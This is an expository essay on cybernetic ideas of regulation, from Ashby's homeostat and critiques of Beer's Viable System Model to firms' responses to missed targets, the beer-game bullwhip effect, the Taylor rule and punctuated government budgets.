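Thomas replies that the critics' idea of freedom is too simple. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had distinguished three things that affect how free a person is: whether obstacles prevent her from doing what she chooses, how wide her range of choices is, and who or what set that range.

Thomas connects the first of these with requisite variety. A conference delegate who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch can have both only if the caterers stock them and she can ask for them. Her range of choices depends largely on what society can produce. Chile's governing coalition estimated that half a million families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. Higher output could make a parent in one of those families freer, if the food and houses reached them. Ulrich gave this too little weight when he dismissed productivity as mere tool design.

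Thomas's answer on who fixes the range is weaker. He argues that Beer's model describes natural regularities and is therefore value-free, so nobody can blame it for how people use it. But this is close to Ulrich's description of the model. To judge the Chilean case, Thomas has to borrow a test from Karl Popper, who called a state free if its citizens can replace the government without bloodshed. President Allende, who had lost three presidential elections before he won one, passes easily. Thomas acknowledges that making this judgement requires going beyond Beer's writings on cybernetics, which concedes Ulrich's main point.

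They still disagree about the remedy. Thomas quotes Popper's view that self-analysis is no substitute for building democratic institutions. That is good advice for a state, but employees at most companies cannot vote their managers out.

Some of Beer's defenders add that an oppressive organisation would not stay viable for long, because people who rejected its goals would work against it. There are many historical counterexamples, including slave plantations that lasted for generations. Another problem is that, on this argument, freedom matters only as long as it helps the organisation survive.

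The title of Bernard Scott's essay recalls Ulrich's, but the essay criticises Luhmann and the philosopher Søren Brier. It relies on the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's distinction between first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems. Von Foerster insisted that social cybernetics must be second-order, so that an observer who enters the system "shall be allowed to stipulate his own purpose". On this view, a factory worker is as much an observer as the consultant who draws the diagram. This is a good answer to the charge that cybernetics has to treat people as components, but it is less help when people's purposes conflict. Scott recommends Gordon Pask's theory of conversation, in which people may reach agreement or agree to disagree, but someone still has to decide what the factory makes in the meantime.

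In *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, Espinosa (2025) replies to the systems scholar Michael Jackson, who had criticised Beer's model as unable to deal with individual, social and political issues. Espinosa argues that Beer and his followers have since answered several of these criticisms, and gives examples of the model being used amid political conflict between many parties. These show that a skilled consultant can combine the model with a debate about aims. Jackson observes in Metaphorum's *The soul of the Viable System Model* that people can use the model differently depending on their philosophical inclinations, so a less democratic consultant could presumably leave the debate out.

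Ulrich proposed asking who benefits from a design, who controls it, whose expertise it relies on, and who speaks for people it affects but does not involve. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds ask each question twice, once for an "is" judgement and once for an "ought" judgement. The questions help show who is acting as Ashby's C and leave room to argue that someone else should, but they cannot prove that a goal is right.

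### Four accounts of one prison service

The prisons of England and Wales show how much the choice of answer matters. Under the Prison Rules, the purpose of training and treating convicted prisoners is to help them "lead a good and useful life". In 2024 the prisons held more than 88,000 people and were almost full. That September, the government began to release many prisoners after 40 per cent of their sentences instead of 50.

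| Where the goal comes from | Essential variables | How early release looks |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Reoffending after release | A success only if released prisoners do not reoffend more |
| Behaviour | Free places | A successful correction |
| A coalition | Cost per prisoner, assaults on staff and public anger, each with a limit that some group insists on | A new bargain, in which ministers risk public anger to relieve the prisons |
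| Separate systems | None for the service as a whole | Lawful, cheaper than building cells and politically risky, with no common measure |

Suppose early release kept a thousand places free but raised the reoffending rate from 30 to 33 per cent. The service would have regulated the number of free places but done worse at its legal purpose. Whether it is a good regulator depends on which variable is meant.

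Where the analyst draws the boundary also matters. Prison governors cannot shorten sentences, so the regulator that kept prison places free must include the ministers who changed the rules. Alexander makes a similar point about housing. An affordable housing bureau may make homes slightly cheaper while other parts of the same government make them much more expensive, but that does not mean the bureau's purpose is to raise prices.

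Prisoners have purposes too, such as seeing their children, but none of these appears in the table. Asking Ulrich's questions would reveal this omission.

### What makes a goal testable

To test whether an organisation is a regulator, an analyst has to specify a measurable variable, its limits, the boundary of the organisation and the period covered before looking at the results. The goal does not have to be morally right or shared by everyone in the organisation. Its source matters less than these specifications, so the limits can come from a statute, a loan agreement or a pattern in the organisation's past behaviour, as long as the test uses later events.

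If a goal is specified in this way, we can predict that when a disturbance pushes the variable towards its limit, the organisation will change what it does and, if necessary, give something else up to bring the variable back. Someone who thought the goal was to keep some prison places free could have predicted in 2023 that ministers would shorten the time prisoners served before they would let the prisons fill up. If reoffending is a goal in the same sense, a rise should lead the service to change its programmes and accept some extra cost. If the service ignored the rise for years, it would not be regulating reoffending, even though reoffending would still be its legal responsibility.

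Conflicts between goals provide the best evidence of which goal an organisation pursues. In an ordinary year, a hospital can shorten the wait for new appointments and see its existing patients on time, so its record is consistent with either goal. When it has too few doctors to do both, the appointments it cancels show which goal it defends.

Organisations can also avoid failure by changing the goal. Berrisford (2017) points out in *Beer's ideas* that a business may "change the variables it measures itself by". A company that replaced every target it missed would appear never to miss one. A fair test would count the miss against the old target and separately assess whether the company had a good reason to change it.

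## How companies respond when results miss the target

A company that misses a target but keeps it can apply its usual methods harder or look for new ones. A thermostat can only repeat its usual response. Ashby described machines that can also change how they respond in *Design for a Brain* (1952), and called them ultrastable. Cyert and March (1963) described companies in much the same way. Researchers have since tested their description on hundreds of samples of firms, with mixed results.

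### Ashby's two loops

An autopilot keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons to roll it left whenever it rolls right. If a mechanic connects the ailerons backwards, the autopilot makes a small roll larger, and keeps doing so as the roll grows. Its feedback still works as designed, but the rule it follows is wrong for a plane with reversed ailerons.

An ultrastable system has a second loop that can replace the rule:

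1. The inner loop responds to disturbances under the current rule.
2. The outer loop monitors whether the essential variables are within their limits, and does nothing while they are.
3. If a variable leaves its limits, the outer loop switches to another rule.
4. If that rule also fails, it switches again, and it stops at the first rule that keeps the variables within limits.

Ashby wrote in 1960 that the outer loop works intermittently and "at a much slower order of speed" than the inner one, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*.

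Ashby built such a machine, the homeostat, from four connected units. Each had a pivoted magnet whose position affected the other three. A switch in each unit set the strength and direction of these effects. Each switch had 25 positions, with values taken from a table of random numbers, so the four switches had 25⁴ = 390,625 possible combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its unit's switch stepped from one position to the next until the magnet came back.

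In one test of his homeostat, Ashby reversed a connection so that a stable unit became unstable, and the first new setting happened to make it stable again. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth worked. The machine rejected settings that let the magnet swing too far, without diagnosing the fault.

Ashby tied two of his homeostat's magnets together with a glass fibre, which made the machine unstable until it reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again. A manufacturer that has arranged its whole business around one large customer could have the same trouble when that customer leaves.

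Ashby thought animals learn in this way. His simplest case is Stentor, a single-celled pond creature. If an experimenter releases a cloud of carmine grains over it, Stentor first bends aside, then briefly reverses the current of water that carries food to its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away. The limits that trigger these changes must be well inside the fatal ones, or the animal would die before it had tried enough responses. Trial and error also succeeds only if some available response works. The biologist Herbert Jennings, whose account of Stentor Ashby quotes, wrote that the creature will reach a condition that relieves it "provided such a condition exists".

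### Cyert and March's firm

The firm in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* runs on standard operating procedures, such as a fixed mark-up on cost or a rule for reordering stock. Its managers compare results with an aspiration level, the result they regard as satisfactory, and keep the procedures while results are above it. When results fall below that level, managers look for a new method until results recover, a process Cyert and March called problemistic search.

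They describe the general idea as an "adaptively rational system", which is very close to Ashby's scheme. As in Ashby's table, outside shocks and the system's own decisions together determine the outcome. The system decides by rules, and becomes more likely to reuse a rule that leads to a state it prefers and less likely to reuse one that leads elsewhere.

It is uncertain whether Cyert and March took this idea from Ashby. Augier (2009), in *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School*, traces their theory to Herbert Simon's work on the limits of human reasoning and to an attempt to improve economists' models of oligopoly pricing. She does not mention Ashby, but this is weak evidence that they developed the idea independently, because the chapter is mainly about the economist Oliver Williamson. Simon was a colleague of both men at Carnegie and knew Ashby's work, so they could have learned of the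 idea through him.

Unlike the homeostat, which chooses its settings at random, managers look first near the symptom and near what they already do. If sales fall, they start with the sales department. They look elsewhere only if that fails, often at departments too weak to defend their budgets. This saves effort when the cause is close to the symptom, but a firm whose sales are falling because its product is obsolete may replace several sales managers before anyone looks at the product.

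A firm's aspirations also move with experience, as well as with the bargaining within its coalition. Researchers often model a firm's aspiration as a weighted average of its previous aspiration and its latest result:

A(t) = a·A(t−1) + (1 − a)·P(t−1)

Here A is the aspiration, P is performance, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the aspiration adjusts. Suppose a firm's return falls from its usual 10 per cent to 6 per cent and stays there. Over three years, the gap between aspiration and result shrinks from 4 points to 0.5 if *a* is 0.5, but only to 2.9 if *a* is 0.9. A firm that adjusts quickly soon has little reason to search, even though its return has not improved.

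*Sticky Aspirations* (Greve, 2002) used a computer simulation to show that firms that adjusted their aspirations slowly performed better at every level of uncertainty tested. These firms also came to dominate when the simulation replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Real radio stations mostly adjusted slowly too, and more slowly in competitive markets. This fits Ashby's condition that the outer loop be slow, though the evidence that slow adjustment improves performance comes from the simulation.

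### What firms do below their aspirations

The theory went largely untested for thirty years. In *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), the organisational researcher Henrich Greve writes that the first good test came about by accident in 1993, when he realised that radio data gathered for an unrelated dissertation could link performance to change.

The resulting study, *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998), compared each American station's audience share with two aspiration levels, its own past share and the shares of its competitors. It then examined whether the station changed its format, for example from country music to news. As the theory predicts, stations became less likely to change as their share rose relative to these aspirations. The decline was much steeper above the aspiration level than below it, so doing even worse made comparatively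 little difference to stations that were already below. Greve found a change in slope at the aspiration level rather than the jump that Ashby's machine would show at its limit.

Later studies disagree. *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback* (Verver, van Zelst and colleagues, 2019) combined 263 effect sizes from 156 studies and found average effects ranging from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on the measure of performance, the kind of aspiration, the response studied and the type of firm. On the scale of a correlation coefficient, even an effect of 0.106 accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation between firms.

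*Organizational responses to performance feedback* (Kotiloglu, Chen and Lechler, 2021) reviewed 113 studies, whose results also vary and sometimes conflict. Some find that firms performing above their aspirations change less, while others find that they change more. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. *Self-assessment versus self-improvement motives*, a meta-analysis of 99 studies, found that firms respond differently depending on whether they are compared with similar firms or with the best performers, especially when results are above aspirations.

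These small average effects suggest that a missed target is a poor predictor of any particular response, but they are weaker evidence against an outer loop. A firm below its aspiration might cut prices, close a plant, buy a rival or spend more on research, and a study that records only research spending will miss the other three. Few firms publish their aspirations, so researchers also have to guess them from past results or competitors' results. If the guess is wrong, the study will classify some satisfied firms as dissatisfied, which makes any real effect look smaller.

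Many studies also treat change and risk as the same thing, although Ashby's theory predicts only change. *Disentangling Risk and Change* (Kacperczyk et al., 2015) traces this habit to researchers who applied prospect theory, a psychological account of how individuals gamble when facing losses, to whole organisations. A radio station that drops experimental jazz for chart hits changes a great deal but may be taking less risk than before.

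Results that are unusually bad one year tend to improve the next, whatever managers do, so a recovery after a change does not show that the change worked. A firm that hires consultants after its worst year will probably see an improvement and may therefore keep a useless method. Ashby's homeostat could safely keep any setting that brought its magnets back within range, because its behaviour depended only on its settings and the magnets' positions.

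### Firms close to failure

The homeostat could try new settings without losing anything, but a firm has to pay for each attempt. Suppose a retailer is losing £1 million a quarter, each new store format takes two quarters to test, and each format has a one-in-four chance of working. If it starts testing with £12 million left, it can test six formats and has an 82 per cent chance of finding one that works. If it waits until it has £6 million, it can test only three, and the chance falls to 58 per cent. This illustrates Ashby's point that the limits that trigger a change of rules must lie well inside the fatal ones.

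Firms may also become less willing to try anything new as failure approaches. The management researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued in 1981 that a threat makes organisations take in less information, concentrate authority at the top and fall back on familiar routines, which they called threat rigidity. This would help if the familiar routine suited the threat, but would be harmful in a crisis like that of 2008, when firms that had given plant managers more power did better in the hardest-hit sectors.

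Audia and Greve (2006), in *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, tried to reconcile rigidity with problemistic search. They noted that most earlier studies had estimated one average effect across all levels of performance, which could hide a difference between firms above and below their aspirations. They studied when Japanese shipbuilders took the risk of expanding their yards. Performance below aspiration made small firms expand less, but it either had no effect on large firms or made them expand more. They reasoned that the same shortfall brings a small firm closer to bankruptcy than a large one, so managers of small firms think about survival instead of the target.

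The result helps explain some of the conflicting findings, since a sample that mixes large and small firms could show no effect. However, size is an indirect measure of how close a firm is to failure. A small yard with poor results may also have wanted to expand but found no bank willing to lend.

A struggling firm can also run out of money by changing too many things at once. *Design for a Self-Regenerating Organization* (Geoghegan and Pangaro, 2004) uses Ashby's example of someone who wants a thousand spinning wheels to stop at the letter A. If each wheel has an even chance of stopping there, spinning them all until they stop at A together would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts, a number with 302 digits. Getting them right one at a time takes about 2,000 spins on average. Spinning them all, then respinning only those that missed, takes about eleven rounds.

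Geoghegan and Pangaro conclude that a company should change part by part, because changing everything at once overwhelms communication between the parts. They draw on long experience at Du Pont and Sun Microsystems but do not test the claim. They also assume that a manager can tell which parts are right. If a shop changes its prices, layout and suppliers in the same month, its manager cannot tell from total profit which change to keep.

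### When correction makes matters worse

A firm can have the right aim and a sensible method and still make its results worse by correcting them. Suppose a warehouse manager tries to remove excess stock but receives the stock report a month late. Let x(t) be the excess in month t, in thousands of cases. Each month the manager cuts stock by a fraction g of the excess in the latest report:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1)

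The fraction g is the gain. If the excess has been 10 for two months, the following months look like this:

| Gain | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With a gain of 1, the manager removes the entire excess in month 1. But the next report still shows an excess of 10, so the manager removes another 10 and creates a shortage. This cycle repeats every six months indefinitely. If the report had been up to date, the same gain would have removed the excess in one month and prevented the cycle.

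Solutions of this equation are built from powers of a number z that satisfies z² − z + g = 0. When g is at most 0.25, both roots are real and lie between 0 and 1, so the error dies away without swinging. When g is above 0.25, the roots are complex, with size √g, so the stock swings. The swings shrink if g is below 1, stay the same size if g is 1, and grow if g is above 1.

Delay affects the outer loop too. If a new pricing policy takes eighteen months to raise profits, and the board replaces any policy that has not worked within six months, it will discard good policies along with bad ones. Each replacement will also cause more disruption. The board could keep changing policies indefinitely without finding out that an early one would have worked.

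### Sterman's supply-chain experiment

Researchers in system dynamics, who study such loops by computer simulation, had already drawn on Cyert and March. In *System Dynamics* (1981), Morecroft cites their work as evidence that real firms decide by much simpler rules than models of perfect rationality imply. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), John Sterman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measured how costly such rules can be when there are delays.

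Sterman used a board game in which four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain or, at the factory, how much to brew. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

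Students and business executives played the game 48 times, and Sterman analysed the eleven games with the most reliable records. The average team ran up costs of $2,028 over 36 weeks, about ten times the benchmark of $204. The benchmark was the lowest cost Sterman could obtain by tuning a simple ordering rule that used only information the players had.

The swings grew as they moved up the chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, but retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 and factories' production at 32. Many players afterwards blamed wild swings in customer demand, although demand had changed only once.

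To explain the orders, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions:

order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·supply line)

The supply line is beer already ordered but not yet delivered. α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close in a week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account, so someone who counted all of it would have a β of 1. The average β was 0.34. A player who is twelve cases short, ignores the supply line and waits four weeks for the first delivery will order 48 extra cases instead of twelve, which is another form of the warehouse manager's mistake.

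Later experiments repeated the main result under easier conditions:

- In Croson and Donohue's *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), players knew how customer demand varied, so they had no hidden change to discover. Orders still swung more further up the chain, and players still neglected the supply line. Showing everyone the stock levels along the chain reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.
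- In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues, including Sterman, kept demand constant and told the players so. The chain began in balance, and everyone could have kept it there by ordering the same amount every week, but the swings appeared anyway. Some players ordered extra as protection against other players' mistakes, which created the instability they feared.
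- Wu and Katok, in *Learning, Communication, and the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), found that experience of the whole chain reduced the swings only when players could also talk to one another beforehand.

So poor forecasting cannot fully explain the swings. The players had a clear goal and enough possible responses, but they used a poor rule and could not rely on one another to use a good one.

Real companies do better than the game suggests. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined American industry data and found the effect among wholesalers, but not generally among retailers or in most manufacturing industries. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) found it in about two-thirds of 4,689 public companies. On average, it added about 16 per cent to the variability of demand. Real firms have computers that count outstanding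 orders, employees who telephone suppliers, and reasons to smooth production. Some amplification may also be sensible, as when a firm orders in bulk to save on transport.

### Growth, strategy and changing the environment

The regulator description fits stock control well. Stock can be measured against a target and responds within weeks, and the same kinds of disturbance recur often enough to tell good rules from bad ones. Format changes at radio stations fit the idea of an outer loop more loosely. The regulator description fits worst when a firm makes a large change without having missed a target.

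In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that firms expand because they have unused resources, such as managers whose current work no longer takes all their time. Such a firm grows even if every result is on target. *A Behavioral Resource-Based View of the Firm* (Pitelis, 2007) combines this theory with Cyert and March's, including their idea of organisational slack. Slack lets managers run experiments that they could not justify as a solution to a problem, which may explain why some studies find that successful firms change more.

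The idea of a regulator explains only part of company strategy. Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, when sales of its iPod music player were at record levels. An ultrastable system would have changed nothing, because no result had fallen below its limit. According to Walter Isaacson's biography, Steve Jobs feared that phones with built-in music players would make the iPod unnecessary. Apple was acting on a predicted disturbance, as Ashby's mouse does when it runs from a cat. The broad idea of a regulator covers this, but it doesn't explain why Apple chose to build a phone or why the phone was good. Ashby's table lists the possible responses in advance, whereas much of strategy consists of inventing new ones.

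Firms also change the environment that produces the disturbances. Cyert and March noticed that firms avoid having to forecast by negotiating stable arrangements, such as long-term contracts, industry-wide pricing conventions and accepted ways of doing business. In Ashby's scheme this changes T, which the regulator is supposed to take as given. An airline that buys fuel at a price fixed for two years no longer has to respond to each rise in the oil price, and a manufacturer that persuades the government to tax imports faces less foreign competition. Both might have steadier profits while making fewer adjustments, and an observer who counted only their responses to disturbances would miss the effect of the fuel contract and the import tax.

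## How governments respond when conditions change

A central bank with an inflation target is the state institution most like Ashby's water bath. It has a measurable goal and can change a short-term interest rate at any meeting. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and sellers find it harder to raise prices. A government as a whole has many aims and usually needs a new political decision for each response, and its record looks quite different.

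### The Taylor rule

The economist John Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap + 2

All quantities are percentages. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target, and the 2 at the end is the neutral real rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend.

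If output is on trend and inflation is on target at 2 per cent, the formula gives an interest rate of 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent, it gives 4 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 7 per cent. Inflation has risen by two points and the interest rate by three, so the real rate has risen from 2 per cent to 3. Borrowing now costs more even after allowing for inflation, which reduces spending and lowers inflation.

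This is feedback in Ashby's sense, because the bank responds to an error in prices without having to know what caused it. The formula closely matched the rates the Federal Reserve set from 1987 to 1992. The main exception came in 1987, when the bank cut rates after the stock market crashed. Taylor thought such exceptions were unavoidable and intended the rule as a guide for people using their judgement.

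### Why a weak response fails

Suppose instead that the bank raises its rate by only half as much as inflation rises. When inflation goes from 2 to 4 per cent, the interest rate goes from 4 to 5, and the real rate falls from 2 to 1. Borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms when prices are already rising too fast, so the bank worsens the error it is trying to correct, as Ashby's autopilot does when its ailerons are connected backwards.

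A simple model shows what happens next. Let x be the gap between inflation and its target, and φ the number of points by which the bank raises its rate for each point of extra inflation. The real rate then exceeds its neutral level by (φ − 1)x. If each point of excess lowers inflation by half a point over the following year, then:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5(φ − 1)·x(t)

Starting from inflation two points above target, the gap develops like this:

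| Response φ | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | −3 | 4.5 | −6.8 | 10.1 |

Economists call the requirement that φ be greater than 1 the Taylor principle. Woodford (2001), in *The Taylor Rule and Optimal Monetary Policy*, traces the explanation of why a weak response is dangerous to an 1898 argument by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. People who expect more inflation see a lower real rate, so they spend more and bring about the inflation they expected. In Woodford's model, a response to output can make up for a slightly weak response to inflation, because lasting inflation also raises output. The bottom row of the table shows the opposite mistake, a response so strong that each correction overshoots. Woodford adds that with a very strong response, small errors in measuring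 inflation would cause violent swings in interest rates.

Economists disagree about how much the Taylor principle explains. John Cochrane argues that interest-rate policy cannot determine inflation on its own, even when it follows the principle. *Generalizing the Taylor Principle* (Davig and Leeper, 2007) shows that a central bank can satisfy the principle in the long run while departing from it a lot for a short time or a little for a long time. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) estimates interest-rate responses to inflation below one for France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the euro area, none of which saw inflation spiral out of control. But when the estimates allow for central banks that move their rates gradually, the estimated long-run responses are above one.

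There is also some direct evidence that following a rule helps. *Historical Performance of Rule-Like Monetary Policy* (2023) compared actual interest rates with Taylor rules in nine countries and found that more rule-like policy went with a more stable economy, mainly because inflation was steadier. The timing of the changes suggests that the policy caused the stability. Stability could still explain some of the link, since a rule is easier to follow in calm times.

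### More targets than instruments

The economist Jan Tinbergen, first director of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, showed in the early 1950s that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments to hit them all. The reason is the same one that two equations with only one unknown generally have no solution.

Suppose output is 2 per cent too low and inflation is two points too high. Suppose also that each one-point cut in the interest rate raises output by 1 per cent and inflation by half a point. The bank would have to cut its rate by two points to correct output, but raise it by four to correct inflation. Extra public spending would not help if it also added half a point of inflation for each 1 per cent of output, because its effects would be a multiple of those of a rate cut. Interest rates and budget deficits overlap in roughly this way, since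 both mainly change total spending in the economy. A cut in sales tax can lower prices while raising output, so it would count as a second instrument.

Tinbergen's rule limits regulators in a way that counting their responses can miss. An interest rate that moves in quarter-point steps between 0 and 10 per cent has 41 settings, or about 5.4 bits of variety. But moving between these settings always changes output and inflation in the same proportion.

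Taylor's formula uses one instrument, the interest rate, to compromise between two targets, inflation and output. With inflation at 4 per cent and output 4 per cent below trend, it gives a rate of 4 + 1 − 2 + 2 = 5 per cent. The real rate is then 1 per cent, so the central bank supports output and accepts that inflation will stay high for longer. In Woodford's simplest model no compromise is necessary, because keeping inflation steady also keeps the output gap steady. This is roughly true when demand changes, but an oil shortage raises prices and lowers output at the same time, and a single interest rate cannot correct both.

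### The inflation of the early 2020s

The Covid pandemic disrupted supply and shifted spending from services to goods. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then raised energy prices. British inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, nine points above target, so by the standard of the water bath the Bank of England failed. Its governor had to write a series of public letters explaining why inflation was so far from target.

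The Federal Reserve also let inflation rise well above 2 per cent. According to Nakamura and colleagues, its interest rate in early 2022 was 11.25 percentage points below the rate given by Taylor's formula, by far the largest gap in a record that starts in 1965. They argue that this was partly deliberate. Goods had to become more expensive relative to services for a while. Holding overall inflation at 2 per cent would have meant pushing down the price of services, which would probably have caused a deep recession. Inflation fell during 2022 and 2023 without a deep recession.

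Nakamura and colleagues also compared central banks that raised rates mostly before July 2022 with those that raised them mostly afterwards. The early group raised rates by an average of 8.5 percentage points and the late group by 4.2. Yet inflation rose by 10.8 points in the early group and 5.9 in the late one. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to credibility. Where people trust a bank to restore low inflation, workers and firms do not build a temporary price rise into their wages and contracts, so the bank has less inflation to correct. As evidence, they show that banks in countries with higher inflation between 1990 and 2019 raised rates more in the early period.

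That pattern fits their explanation but does not rule out a simpler one, that the early group faced larger shocks and raised rates more because inflation was higher. Hungary and Poland, for example, were in that group and depended heavily on Russian energy.

If the explanation is right, credibility works like the tortoise's shell, because it blunts disturbances without a separate response to each. But a central bank has to build credibility through its earlier responses. In 1982 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker kept its interest rate as much as 8.35 percentage points above the rate given by Taylor's formula, partly to convince the public that it was serious about inflation. Nakamura and colleagues doubt that letting inflation pass would work again while people still remember the first time.

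*Targeted Taylor rules*, from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that central banks should respond less strongly to inflation caused by supply than to inflation caused by demand, partly because some supply shocks are short-lived. A bank that follows this advice has to identify the cause of inflation while events are still unfolding, which ordinary feedback does not require.

A central bank can also follow a good rule with bad data. With the figures available at the time, Taylor's formula closely fits American interest rates between 1966 and 1979, a period that ended in severe inflation. On average, the Federal Reserve thought output was six percentage points further below its potential than later estimates show. Under the formula, an error of that size makes the interest rate three points too low.

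At the other extreme, the bank can run out of responses. Between 2009 and 2011 the formula gave interest rates well below zero. A central bank cannot cut rates that far, because people can hold cash instead. With its usual instrument stuck, like the rudder in Ashby's example, the Federal Reserve had to try other methods, such as buying bonds.

### Budgets that stand still and then jump

A central bank's committee can change its interest rate every few weeks, but most government programmes change only when a politician notices them. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner collected yearly changes in each category of American federal spending since 1947. Most changes were tiny and a few were very large. *Explaining Punctuations* extends the data to 2009 and finds the same distribution, with a high central peak, very wide tails and unusually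 few moderate changes between them.

A regulator that responded in proportion to events would probably produce a different distribution of budget changes. The pressure on a budget in any year is the sum of influences such as prices, population and news. If these are numerous and largely independent, their sum roughly follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and so would a proportional response. Changes of more than two standard deviations would then be about 700 times as common as changes of more than four.

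*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) found that budget changes in many Western democracies instead follow a power function, in which their frequency falls much more slowly as their size increases. For example, if frequency fell with the square of size, a change twice as large would be only four times rarer. The pattern held in presidential and parliamentary systems and at different levels of government, though its details varied with each country's institutions.

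Jones and Baumgartner attribute the jumps to limited attention. A government can deal with only a few issues at a time, so it neglects the rest until the accumulated error is too large to ignore. Suppose the need for flood defences grows by 2, 3, 1, 3 and 2 per cent of the original budget over five years. A proportional regulator would increase spending by those amounts each year. A government that ignores any shortfall below 10 per cent would do nothing for four years and then add 11 per cent at once.

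However, the pressure on the government may itself be uneven. PoliSciData's *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes* summarises a paper which finds that measures such as public opinion vary more in some periods than in others. If half the years are calm, with a standard deviation in pressure of 1 per cent, and half are turbulent, with one of 5 per cent, a government that responded in exact proportion to the pressure would still make about thirty times as many changes beyond four standard deviations as a normal distribution would predict.

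Uneven pressure probably does not fully explain the jumps in policy. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compared several stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three countries, resistance to change increased at later stages. If events alone caused the jumps, it is not obvious why change would be more abrupt at those stages.

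Even so, jumps do not prove that a government is failing to regulate. A thermostat's output also jumps, because its heater is either on or off, and an ultrastable system changes its rules only when a variable crosses a limit. Budget data record what the government did (R in Ashby's scheme), not whether the essential variables stayed within bounds. In the flood example, the delay is harmless if no serious flood comes in the first four years. Finding out whether the government regulates flooding would require data on how many homes flooded.

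### Officials who watch a few variables

The political scientist John Steinbruner had already proposed an explanation of such behaviour based on how individual officials decide. *The Cybernetic Theory of Decision* (1974) contrasts an analytic account with a cybernetic one. In the first, an official lists the options, predicts what each would lead to, and weighs gains of one kind against losses of another. In the second, the official watches a few variables and responds to them with established routines, without predicting the consequences.

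An engineer who opens a sluice whenever the river reaches three metres is deciding cybernetically in Steinbruner's sense. The engineer needs no theory of rainfall, and the routine may work for decades. But it fails if a new housing estate changes where the water goes, because the gauge doesn't measure that. A large organisation divides a complicated problem among many such officials, each monitoring their own variable. The engineer may therefore flood a farm that is another department's responsibility, without anyone deciding that the town mattered more than the farm.

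Steinbruner's main case was the Multilateral Force, an American plan of the early 1960s for a fleet of ships that would carry nuclear missiles and have crews from several NATO countries. Its supporters in the State Department promoted it for years, although most allies showed little enthusiasm, until President Johnson let it drop. Steinbruner argued that officials who had weighed all the consequences would have behaved differently. However, he needed a second theory, from psychology, to explain why the supporters interpreted discouraging news to fit their existing beliefs, so this single case is weak support for either theory.

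The cybernetic account is more convincing for routine work. Officials who start from last year's budget and check only a few indicators will make small changes most of the time. They will also miss slow trends that their indicators don't capture, which is one way the errors that Jones and Baumgartner describe can build up.

### The public as a thermostat

Voters may be able to correct some of the errors that officials miss. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, drew on Deutsch among others for a model in which the public supplies the error signal:

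R = P* − P

Here P is the current level of a policy, such as defence spending, P* is the level the public wants, and R is the public's demand for more. When the government spends more, P rises and R should fall, just as a thermostat stops signalling for heat as a room warms up.

Surveys seldom ask how much people would like the government to spend, but the American General Social Survey has regularly asked whether it spends too much or too little. Wlezien subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" and compared yearly changes in the result with the money Congress approved between 1977 and 1991. He also included how many people disliked the Soviet Union, since desired defence spending probably depended on the perceived Soviet threat.

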